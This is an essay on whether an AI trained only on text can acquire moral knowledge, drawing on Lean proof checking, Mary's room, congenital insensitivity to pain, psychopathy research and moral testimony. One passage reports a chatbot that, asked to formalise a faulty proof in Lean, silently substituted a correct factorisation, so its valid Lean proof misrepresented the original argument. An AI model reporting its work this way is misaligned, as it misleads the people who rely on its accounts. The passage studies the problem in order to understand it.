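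Lane calls these foundational principles "core moral propositions", the smallest set of moral truths that can justify all the others. Lane examines four theories according to which people can know them a priori, including Henry Sidgwick's theory of self-evident axioms, which Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have developed. Lane finds that in each theory, some of the core propositions either can't be known a priori or are too indeterminate for the role the theory gives them.

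Such a dilemma might arise in the doctor's case. "Do not harm people without good reason" seems to need no evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the lie was a harm. "Do not deceive a competent adult about something that is his to decide" is more informative, but someone who knew nothing about how people cope with bad news might wonder why this rule should take priority over sparing them fear. A defender of a priori ethics would answer that facts about coping only help us apply a deeper principle, perhaps one about respect. Lane could ask whether that principle is specific enough to yield the rule about deception.

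If Lane is right, philosophers who rely on thought alone are worse placed to acquire ethical knowledge than a text-only system, which has read accident statistics and the letters of dying patients. Lane allows for methods that combine reasoning with experience, and a system could use them with experience reported by others. But unlike Euler's readers, who can confirm his conclusion for themselves, it would have to rely on other people's observations of how people live.

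### What a proof checker adds

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for spelling out mathematical arguments in full. Lean works only with symbols, so a text-only system can use it to test its mathematics without relying on human opinion.

Checking matters because small errors accumulate. Suppose a system gets each step of a 50-step proof right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that the whole proof is right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the system makes five independent attempts, there is about a 90% chance that at least one is entirely correct, but it may need a checker to identify which one. If it can check every step as it goes and retry the ones that fail, it will need only about 51 tries at individual steps, on average, to complete the proof.

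AI systems produced a lot of new mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that in May the company shared an AI-generated disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model may well have trained on more than text, but the proofs are written arguments.

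Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes one such problem. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

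A written proof may be wrong even when the Lean proof accompanying it passes. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof of the same theorem. The valid Lean proof was therefore no evidence that the original argument worked.

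They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate is stronger in the paper than in the Lean code. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Lean's check of the theorem can therefore be trustworthy even when the paper needs separate checking.

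Someone could write a moral argument in Lean too. Its premises could be that it is wrong to deceive a competent adult about something that is his to decide and that the doctor did this, and its conclusion that the doctor acted wrongly. Lean would accept this argument, but it would also accept the duellist's argument that a gentleman must fight. Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and most moral disagreements are about the premises.

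Moral arguments also tend to be short. At 98% reliability per step, a three-step argument is free of slips about 94% of the time, so a checker that caught every slip would prevent few moral errors. Translation into Lean would be a bigger problem than it is in mathematics, because words like "competent" and "deceive" have no agreed formal definitions. Whoever wrote the Lean version would have to make many of the contested decisions before the checker ran.

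Mathematics also has unproved premises. But when mathematicians disagree about an axiom, they can state their results as what follows if the axiom holds. A moral philosopher can do this too, but the doctor can't, because he has to either answer his patient honestly or lie.

### Filling gaps and finding errors

A system without a checker might still correct its training data by looking for claims that don't fit together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has offered this as a reason not to worry too much about gaps and errors in what models read. He described a "relatively simple web of truth" in which true things connect and lies do not. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) asks whether moral truths form such a web.

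Truths are systematic, in Queloz's sense, when they are consistent and support one another, so that people can infer some from the rest. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who imagines a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross in the left-hand square of the middle row. If a list of facts about the grid were missing "the cross is not in the third column", people could infer it from other facts on the list: there is exactly one cross, it isn't in the first or third row, and it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row.

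A system could use such connections to fill gaps in what it has read. It could also use them to find errors, much as a detective can. If several witnesses agree on a false story, it will probably eventually conflict with something the detective has firmly established. She can then reconsider how far to trust each witness.

Queloz argues that moral truths are much less systematic if value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams are right. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict by nature, and that no common unit or general rule settles the conflicts. If two atlases disagree about whether Paris is west or east of Prague, at least one is wrong. But truthfulness can be a reason to tell a dying man what his scan shows while kindness is a reason not to, and neither consideration need be a mistake. A doctor who rightly tells the truth may still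 regret the fear he causes, because the value he overrode was real. A system that treated every such conflict as an error to remove would have a distorted picture of morality.

Gaps in ethical knowledge are also harder to fill. Suppose a training set contained everything people had written about truthfulness and kindness except their verdicts on lying to the dying. In Rescher's grid, the remaining facts determine the missing one, but on the pluralist view, the general truths about the two values don't determine the missing verdict, because someone has to judge which value matters more in this situation. Queloz adds that the person who has to act must make this judgment herself. A model could not make it for her, even if it accurately predicted which considerations she would find relevant.

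Queloz discusses Kaleido, a language model that lists the values at stake in a situation. For a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, it can list both "Honesty" and "Friend's well-being" and score the relevance of each. This could remind a person of a value she had overlooked. But Kaleido's training data came from GPT-4, so the scores roughly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention each value, not how much honesty matters to this friendship.

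Pluralism makes ethics unsystematic only to a degree. As Ross's account of duties shows, considerations can conflict without contradicting each other. The doctor's lie can be wrong in one respect and right in another, just as a road can be shorter but more dangerous. Pluralism is therefore compatible with consistency. If pluralism is true, it mainly threatens our ability to infer one verdict from others. If utilitarians are right that everything valuable is valuable as a form of well-being, moral truths could be as systematic as Amodei hopes.

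People have also used consistency to expose serious moral errors. Franklin recalls the 1858 debates between Stephen Douglas and Abraham Lincoln, in which Douglas claimed that the men who wrote the Declaration of Independence meant only white men when they wrote that all men are created equal. Franklin thinks Douglas was probably right about what they meant, but Lincoln argued that the principle implied equality for everyone. A system trained on the Declaration and on defences of slavery could detect the same conflict between the two.

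Detecting the inconsistency would not show which side to give up. Lincoln extended the principle, while John C. Calhoun, who defended slavery, rejected it, and either change removes the inconsistency. Queloz suggests that a model could break ties between equally coherent bodies of claims by giving special weight to authoritative sources. A good atlas would work for geography, but to choose such a source in ethics, the developers would already have to know a good deal about right and wrong.

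### Good reasoning from bad starting points

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought. The essay describes philosophy as "a mostly a priori domain", in which progress doesn't have to wait for experiments. It puts the odds at roughly 60% that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Philosophers can rarely verify their answers, but people seem to know many things they can't verify directly. For instance, people know that stars still exist after receding beyond the edge of the visible universe, where nobody can see them.

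Astronomers can have unverifiable knowledge about stars they cannot see, but this knowledge is not a priori, because they extrapolate from theories they have tested on stars they can see. Moral knowledge might likewise go beyond what people can verify and still depend on experience. If so, faster thinking would not be enough to produce it.

Bentham's Bulldog objects more directly that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent while leaving its wrong starting points in place. Boyd faced a similar objection. Queloz's argument strengthens this objection, since conflicts among moral beliefs are a less reliable sign of error than conflicts among beliefs about geography.

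The essay considers a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for getting around this problem. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason by different standards. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might give more weight to simple theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful one about ethics. The proposal requires that the standards that succeed in these subjects also succeed in ethics, but it doesn't require ethics to be like mathematics in other ways.

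Bentham's Bulldog admits that the correct moral view might depend on having the right intuitions to begin with, and that a system could excel at mathematics without them. The Greeks are a discouraging precedent, since they invented rigorous geometry in societies that kept slaves. Franklin admires Plato's idea that geometry prepares the mind for ethics, but still concludes that devotion to mathematics doesn't automatically bring insight into the good.

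The essay also suggests trusting answers on which very different systems agree. Agreement is good evidence when the systems reach their answers independently, but systems that learned from the same books could agree because they absorbed the same mistakes.

In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and observes that current models already agree that intense, pointless pain is bad. But a system could agree with people about this without being able to see it for itself, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that one unable to feel pleasure or pain might be unable to see why pleasure is desirable and pain isn't. Mathematics seems to present no such obstacle, since nobody needs to have felt anything in particular to see that there are infinitely many primes.

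## Does ethical knowledge require having felt or perceived anything?

People who think a system without feelings can't know right from wrong may mean that nobody can know pain is bad without having felt it, or that nobody can have the concept of wrongness without being prone to guilt, anger or other moral emotions. Or they may mean that ethical knowledge requires the senses, since people seem to recognise some wrongs just by watching them happen. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, someone who can't feel pain can still feel guilty, and a psychopath who feels little guilt can still see an assault.

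### Mary, Ruth and the hot stove

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From lectures on a black-and-white television she learns every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out Jackson's reasoning. If physicalism is true, and everything is physical, Mary already knew all there was to know about human colour vision. But she seems to learn what it is like to see colours when she leaves, and what she learns seems to include truths. Jackson concluded that physicalism is false, but he changed his mind in the late 1990s. People who reject the argument still disagree about where it goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* mentions a similar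 example that Howard Robinson invented in the same year, about a deaf scientist who knows everything about the physical processes involved in hearing.

In a parallel case for ethics, Ruth has never felt pain but has read everything ever written about it, from the physiology of nerves to the diaries of people with gallstones. She knows that people scream, beg for morphine and give up a great deal to make pain stop, and she believes that it is bad. After a new treatment repairs her nerves, she puts her hand on a hot stove and feels pain for the first time.

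Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2010) argues that someone in this position gains new normative knowledge, that is, knowledge of what matters or what people have reason to do. Ruth would learn from the burn why pain is bad and why it is wrong to inflict it. This claim is most plausible if pain is bad because of how it feels, a view Kahane defended in *Pain, dislike and experience* (2009). If pain were bad only because people want it to stop, Ruth could have learned why it is bad by reading.

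Ruth may not learn a new truth from the burn. She could already have said, correctly, that pain is bad because of how it feels. Now she can add that it feels like *this*. Some physicalists think that Mary, likewise, only comes to know an old fact in a new way. A passenger without a watch may know that her train leaves at noon and still learn something when the station clock strikes twelve, though the timetable hasn't changed. If Ruth is like the passenger, she already knew the moral truth but lacked one way of grasping it.

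But lacking a way of grasping one truth can keep her from learning others. Suppose Ruth is a nurse, and a patient has to choose between an hour of severe pain and a month of dull ache. If enough people have been through both and reported which was worse, Ruth can look it up. If nobody has, a colleague who has felt pain can at least try to imagine the two, but Ruth can't. The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains only abilities of this kind, such as being able to imagine red. Even on their view, Ruth would be worse at working out how much an unfamiliar pain matters.

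Ruth probably doesn't gain a motive from the stove. People who have burned themselves may be quicker to pull a child away from one, but knowing what pain is like and wanting to relieve it can each occur without the other. A torturer knows what pain is like and uses that knowledge, while Ruth may have sat up for years with patients whose pain she couldn't imagine.

Having the sensation may not be enough either. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* cites many published cases of patients who report feeling pain but not finding it unpleasant. Someone who had only ever felt pain in that way might be as puzzled as Ruth about why anyone minds it. So the experience that matters seems to be finding something unpleasant, and pain is just one example. Ruth has been sick, lonely and frightened, so if she reads that pain is bad in something like the way nausea is bad, she can begin to understand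 why people mind it.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that all our simple ideas are copies of things we have sensed or felt. He allowed an exception, because he thought a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could form the idea of the missing shade by himself. Ruth may be in that man's position, but a text-only system is in the position of someone who has never seen any colour. Even Mary had seen black, white and grey on her television.

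All this concerns wrongs that consist in making someone suffer. The man whose doctor lied to him never found out, so if the doctor wronged him, the wrong did not consist in anything he felt. Someone could accept everything Kahane says about pain and still think Ruth, or a text-only system, can know this lie was wrong.

### What blind people know about colour

Mary's room is a thought experiment, but many real people have never seen colour. In a statement from the National Eye Institute (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes an intuition, dating back to John Locke, that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are "yellow" but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

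*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), a study from Bedny's group, found that people born blind understood, as sighted people did, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This takes more than memorising that bananas are yellow, because one has to understand that colour is tied to being a banana in a way that it isn't tied to being a car. Barratt, writing for the BPS Research Digest, adds that blind participants made much the same inferences as sighted ones about objects that were new to them, and considers it almost certain that the knowledge came from language. Bedny is more cautious in Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way as* (2021), where she offers casual learning through conversation and reading as a hypothesis and says that nobody yet knows when it happens.

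Blind people do less well on some questions about appearance. Inverse reports on an earlier study by the same group, in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups did equally well in most cases, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes exceptions. For example, sighted participants ranked bears above cows in size and blind participants did not, though everyone put elephants and rhinos ahead of both.

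The animals study also suggests how the blind participants got their answers. The two groups disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people find an animal's colour easier to put into words than its shape or texture. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour. They seem instead to have reasoned from what kind of animal it was. Someone who knows that bats are mammals can work out that they have fur, but not that they are brown. This gives some reason to hope that a text-only system could judge cases its training data never mentions, as long as the judgement follows from something more general.

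Blind people share even some of the associations that colours have for sighted people. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people do.

Locke therefore underestimated how much people can understand through language, and text-only models that recover the structure of colour are further evidence of this. He may still have been right that a blind person doesn't know what yellow looks like. None of the tasks tested that, and it is hard to see how one could. Whether Ruth needs the moral equivalent of knowing what yellow looks like depends on why pain matters. If it matters because of what it does to people's plans, sleep and tempers, she is in the same position as the blind participants reasoning about bananas. If it matters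 because of how it feels, the colour experiments don't show whether someone can understand why it matters without having felt it.

### People who have never felt pain

People very like Ruth exist. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied twelve patients with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition. Neurocritic (2006) describes the tests in *Misery and Empathy*. None of the patients flinched or grimaced at pinpricks, hard pressure or extreme heat and cold. They rated from 1 to 10 how much pain another person would feel in imaginary situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. They also judged pain from facial expressions and watched video clips of accidents that didn't show the victims' faces, including one of a skateboarder landing on his back.

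The patients rated the written situations much as other people did, and they recognized pain in faces about as readily. They gave the video clips lower ratings, which varied more from patient to patient, and reported less distress at them. Among the patients, but not the others, those who scored higher on a general test of emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings.

The written situations are the part of the study closest to learning from text, and the patients did well on them. But with only twelve patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. People also talk constantly about dentists' drills and mosquito bites, so the accidents were a better test of judging something new. A nurse who underestimated injuries in that way would give too little morphine to anyone who didn't groan. That would be a moral mistake, although she might agree with her colleagues about every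 principle.

Empathic patients seem to have used other feelings to make up for some of what they lacked. In a short account of later brain scans by Danziger's group, *Walking a fine line* reports that watching someone else in pain activated two of the same brain regions in the patients as in other people, and that activity in some regions was stronger in the more empathic patients. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, the pain researcher Marco Loggia compares their situation with that of a man trying to understand menstrual pain, or of anyone who feels sorry for a dog with a hurt tail. People often extend sympathy beyond their own experience, but they start from some experience, and these results don't show how far someone could get without any.

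### Feeling that an act is wrong

Sentimentalists think that moral judgment depends on emotion. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that people who examine a wilful murder from every side will find motives, passions and thoughts, but won't find the vice until they look inward and notice their own feeling of disapproval. He concluded that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

Jesse Prinz gives a modern version in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He argues that to believe an act is wrong is to have a sentiment against it, which is a standing disposition to have certain emotions. Someone who believes that lying to the dying is wrong tends to feel guilty if she does it and angry or contemptuous if somebody else does. She need not feel anything at the moment of judging, so people who calmly judge such a lie to be wrong are not counterexamples. A text-only system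 has no feelings by definition, so even if it argues well, it has no moral beliefs on Prinz's account.

Prinz is also a relativist, which softens the result. He thinks that what is wrong depends on people's sentiments, much as what is funny depends on their sense of humour. Someone with no sense of humour could still learn from reviews which jokes get laughs. Similarly, a text-only system could learn which acts are wrong without ever condemning anything. The same holds on the cruder view that "wrong" just means "condemned by one's society".

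Sentimentalists hold that moral concepts require emotion, and experiments in which emotions sway moral judgments support part of this view. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and the participants then judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained that word. But alcohol also sways moral judgments without being part of the concept of wrongness. To show that moral concepts require emotion, a sentimentalist needs to find people who lack the concept because they lack the emotion.

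In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett uses the case of autism to argue against sentimentalism. She observes that many autistic people have great difficulty telling what others feel, yet they are often unusually conscientious. Some work out how their actions affect people through observation and explicit reasoning, because they think they ought to get it right. Kennett takes this to support Kant over Hume. She argues that concern to act on good reasons makes someone a moral agent, and that the psychopath's deeper failing is that he lacks this concern.

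Kennett's argument works well against the claim that morality requires easily sharing other people's feelings, but less well against Prinz. People who have difficulty reading distress can still care about it once they notice it, and many autistic people care a great deal. They also feel guilt and anger. And it is unclear whether "concern" for reasons is free of feeling. If Kennett is right, a text-only system wouldn't need empathy, but it would still need to care whether its reasons were good, and it is uncertain what caring would mean in a system that feels nothing.

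### What psychopathic offenders know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose traits include shallow emotion, dishonesty and a lack of guilt and empathy. Psychopathic offenders are therefore the obvious people for sentimentalists to study, and most of the research uses a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel designed for children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the experimenter describes a misdeed, such as pushing a child off a swing or talking in class without raising one's hand, and asks whether it is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at another school. By their fourth birthday, most children answer differently for the two sorts of misdeed. They think pushing would be wrong whatever the teacher said, and usually give the harm as a reason, but they think a teacher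 can change the rule about raising hands.

In 1995, James Blair tested whether ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders distinguished harming someone from breaking a convention. The psychopathic group did not. Blair proposed that people learn to treat harm differently because other people's distress upsets them, and that psychopaths do not learn this.

Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, finds the result strange because, if these men saw rules about harm as mere conventions, they should have agreed that permission makes hitting acceptable. Instead, they insisted that even talking in class would be wrong whatever anyone said. Blair suggested that the prisoners took every rule very seriously because they hoped to look reformed. One could equally conclude that they saw all rules as moral.

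In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove participants' incentive to look good. They told 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy that exactly half of the listed misdeeds would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out which. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders did, though some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

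Levy thinks the change of format also changed the question. Blair had asked the men what they thought was wrong, whereas participants in the newer test had to say what ordinary people would think, which is a question about attitudes. Someone can keep track of how others use "wrong" without believing that an act is wrong, let alone knowing it. Levy sees support for his reading in the finding that IQ explained about half of the differences in performance, since clever people can pick up a pattern in how others talk. The emotional component of the psychopathy score, however, did predict worse performance.

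A text-only system should find the forced-choice version easiest, so it would be risky to infer from a good score that it had moral beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, even Blair's version is meant to identify only whether a judgment is a *moral* judgment, as opposed to one about etiquette. A moral judgment can be false, so a fanatic who thought that heretics must burn, whatever the law said, would pass.

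Larger bodies of evidence make the psychopaths' deficit look small. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for under 3% of the variation in choices and about 1% of the variation in reasoning. Besides, the unusual choice was to sacrifice one person to save several, which a utilitarian would call correct.

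One reading of such results is that psychopaths know right from wrong and don't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* fits this reading. Another reading is that standard dilemmas miss the moral judgments that psychopathy affects. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that these dilemmas test abstract principles, and it separates judgments about hurting people physically from judgments about causing them emotional distress. People with strong psychopathic traits judged differently from others when asked about frightening people. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers asked American online workers either whether they found an act acceptable or whether society would. The answers suggested that psychopathy goes with differences both in personal standards and in understanding of society's standards.

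People with weak moral emotions know most of what others know about which acts are wrong, or at least about which acts others call wrong, so they don't give the sentimentalist the clear case she needs. They seem to differ from others over wrongs that consist in what the victim feels, and Ruth would have the most trouble with these too.

### Seeing that an act is wrong

Gilbert Harman imagined someone who turns a corner and sees a group of hoodlums set fire to a cat. She can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Robert Audi's *Moral Perception* (2013) accepts that people literally perceive wrongness in such cases, and compares this to seeing that a friend is angry. Anger has no colour or shape, but people see it by seeing the flushed face and the clenched jaw. Similarly, Audi thinks someone can perceive that an act is wrong by perceiving the features that make it wrong and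 responding to them with a sense that the act doesn't fit the situation. This account helps non-naturalists because the burning cat causes the perception, so the wrongness itself doesn't have to cause anything.

Väyrynen offers a simpler explanation in *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018). The witness sees a cat on fire and people laughing, and judges from this that it is wrong. She has made the step so often that she no longer notices it. Two people watching a bullfight from the same seats can disagree about whether it is cruel. Audi can reply that training affects perception itself, since a radiologist sees a tumour where a patient sees a grey smudge. It is hard to say what observation would show whether the witness has trained perception or a fast habit of thought.

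If Väyrynen is right, the senses only supply the facts, and a description can often supply them too. Audi's view is not much worse for a text-only system, because he thinks we can know that something is wrong through self-evident principles like Ross's as well as through perception. The serious difficulty is that descriptions leave things out. The cruelty of a remark can lie in the tone of voice, and the person who writes the remark down may not mention the tone, or may not have heard it as cruel.

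A person can witness a wrong without recognising it. Anyone at the bedside when the doctor lied about the scan would have seen a gentle man and a relieved patient. They would have needed to know the scan result, which was in the file, to recognise what was wrong.

### What these people had besides words

None of the people in these studies learned about the world from text alone. The blind participants had touched bananas and stroked cats, and they learned language by talking with people in the same room. According to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, people with that condition can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* adds that they can also feel vibration and the position of their bodies. Danziger's patients could also see other people wince, and they could draw on their own fears and disappointments. Psychopathic offenders feel pain,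 and although they feel less guilt and empathy, they still want many things, so they know what it is like when someone frustrates them.

Each group lacks a different kind of experience, so even if each can do without the one it lacks, it doesn't follow that anyone could do without all of them. Blind people's knowledge of colour may depend on touch and hearing, and the knowledge that Danziger's patients have of pain may depend on fear. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, is as close as real people come to losing several at once, but she still had touch, and she learned what "water" meant while it ran over her hand.

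The comparison is unfair to a text-only system in one respect. A blind child learns about colour from the small amount of talk and reading in one childhood, whereas a language model may train on trillions of words, including what blind people have written about learning colour words and what people who can't feel pain have written about guessing at it. That much more text might close some of the gaps in these studies, most obviously whether bears are larger than cows. It is less likely to show how badly a fall hurts when the victim makes no sound, because fewer people have written about that.

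## Can moral understanding be passed on in words?

A traveller can believe a stranger who tells her when the next train leaves without anyone finding it odd, but if she believes him just as readily about whether it is wrong to eat meat, she seems to have made a mistake, even if he is thoughtful and happens to be right. A text-only system gets all its ethics from strangers, so it matters what is wrong with believing them in this way.

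*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) narrows the puzzle to what Hills calls pure moral testimony, a verdict without reasons that the hearer accepts only because someone said it. Nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, although the answer bears on whether to eat them. It is also fine to ask the friend for moral advice and think critically about what she says. But if people can know moral truths and pass them on by pure testimony, as they do with chemistry, it is strange that anyone should hesitate to accept them.

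People feel that they should make up their own minds about moral questions. A lack of moral knowledge to pass on wouldn't explain this, because people should then stop making moral judgments altogether. Hills responds to the suggestion that reliable moral judges are hard to find by arguing that the hearer only needs someone who is right about the question at hand, and that general doubts about people's moral reliability also apply to the hearer's own judgment.

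### Knowing that it is wrong and seeing why

Hills's own explanation is that testimony can give someone moral knowledge but usually can't give her moral understanding. She treats understanding as a set of six abilities. Suppose the doctor's lie to the dying man was wrong because it took away a decision that was his to make. Someone who understands this can normally:

1. follow another person's explanation of why the lie was wrong;
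2. explain why it was wrong in her own words;
3. conclude that the lie was wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that it took the decision away from him;
4. draw the right conclusion from similar facts in a different case, such as that of a lawyer who hides a settlement offer from a client;
5. give the right reason when she knows only that the doctor's lie was wrong;
6. give the right reason when she knows only that the lawyer acted wrongly.

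Someone who has only heard that the lie was wrong may be unable to do most of this. Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as knowing how to swim, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from a description.

Hills thinks moral understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases and partly because it lets them act for the right reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only out of self-interest, and who therefore deserves no moral credit. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. She thinks relying on testimony falls short of an ideal but is sometimes acceptable, and that someone with poor judgment may do best to find a wise adviser and obey.

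Robert Howell thinks the problem with moral testimony is its effect on character. A woman who learns from a trusted friend that she should give to the needy may know that giving is right but feel no desire to give and have no conviction of her own, and the belief may have little connection with her other beliefs. Hills replies that those connections can form later.

Neither Hills nor Howell denies that the hearer has knowledge. If they are right, a text-only system could learn from testimony that the doctor's lie was wrong, but it might not understand why, and reading the verdict would not make it virtuous.

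### In defence of taking someone's word

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. People rely on it all the time and call it advice. For example, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. A schoolgirl who can't tell whether her friends are teasing or bullying a new classmate asks someone else. The person asking may be biased, or the adviser may have had more practice at making moral judgments. Sliwa compares this practice to learning to read X-rays, since people have to look at many of them to learn which white blotches are signs of disease.

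Sliwa thinks the question about meat seems odd because sensible people disagree about it, so the answer depends on whom one happens to ask. Similarly, the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by believing the first expert she meets. In another much-discussed example, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is disturbing that he needs to ask, but since he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. In other cases, the person asking merely wants someone to blame if things go badly.

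Hills accepts that these factors explain part of the puzzle, but not that they obviously explain all of it. An example from Karen Jones, which Hills and Sliwa both discuss, suggests that each of them is partly right. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but can recognise only flagrant cases, so Jones thinks he should believe the women he lives with when they call a man sexist. If he still had to ask them about every case ten years later, he would have been right to ask each time, but he would lack something worth having. Their testimony would have left him with a deficiency he already had.

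Sliwa thinks testimony can sometimes help people gain moral understanding. If a speaker says that an act is wrong *because it is cruel*, the hearer can learn both that it is wrong and why. People rely heavily on textbooks and lectures to understand physics, and she sees no reason why ethics should be different.

### Verdicts and explanations

Most of this debate is about moral verdicts given without reasons, but a model's training data also includes court judgments, novels, sermons and philosophy papers, many of which give reasons at length. *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (Jones and Schroeter 2014) describes Tobias Steinig's view that people who pass on reasons are arguing or instructing rather than testifying. Hills's later paper, also called *Moral testimony* (2019), distinguishes transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation,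 a method of teaching that gives her first-hand knowledge. The doubts about moral testimony apply mainly to transmission.

To see what reasons add, imagine a learner who receives only these verdicts:

- A doctor tells a dying man that his cancer is an inflammation. Wrong.
- A nurse says nothing about the prognosis to a patient who asked never to hear bad news. Not wrong.
- A woman lies to her husband to keep his birthday party a surprise. Not wrong.
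- A broker tells a client that a failing fund is sound. Wrong.

The learner might infer that it is wrong to say false things about health or money, or that it is wrong to deceive people about important matters that are theirs to decide. Both principles fit the list, but only under the second is it wrong for a surgeon, without saying anything false, to deliberately let a patient go on believing that there is only one treatment when there are two. If someone explains that the doctor's lie was wrong because it took away the man's choice, the learner has good reason to condemn the surgeon too.

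A longer list of verdicts could also identify the right principle. If every new verdict eliminates half the principles that still fit, ten verdicts can narrow a thousand principles down to about one, and twenty can do the same for a million. But no list can help a learner choose between two explanations that agree about every case. One person might think that deception is wrong when it takes away people's choices, and for that reason. Another might think that deception is wrong only because God forbids it, and that God forbids exactly those deceptions that take away people's choices. They would agree with every verdict but give different reasons. So someone can learn to judge new cases from verdicts alone, but may not be able to learn from them why her judgments are right.

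Explanations are weak in a different way, because a learner can memorise them. A student who answers every exam question with "it violated his autonomy" will often be right. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of moral explanations from 13 language models, raises a similar worry that the explanations may resemble reasoning the models never carried out.

Even if understanding takes practice, some kinds of reading can provide that practice. A student who covers up the solution in a textbook, tries the problem and then checks her answer is practising, and pre-training resembles this more than it resembles ordinary reading. When a text in the training data contains the words "The lawyer wronged his client because", the model has to predict the reason that follows, which gives it a great deal of practice at something close to Hills's fifth and sixth abilities. But training compares the prediction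 with whatever the author wrote, so bad explanations train the model as effectively as good ones.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that someone who already grasps the relevant reasons can gain moral understanding from even a short remark. In one example, a girl knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but has never thought about her brother's pain. Her mother says that hitting him is just as wrong, and the girl sees why. In another, a man who thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent animals orders cuttlefish, and his sister tells him how clever they are. Both hearers connect the new information to reasons they already understand.

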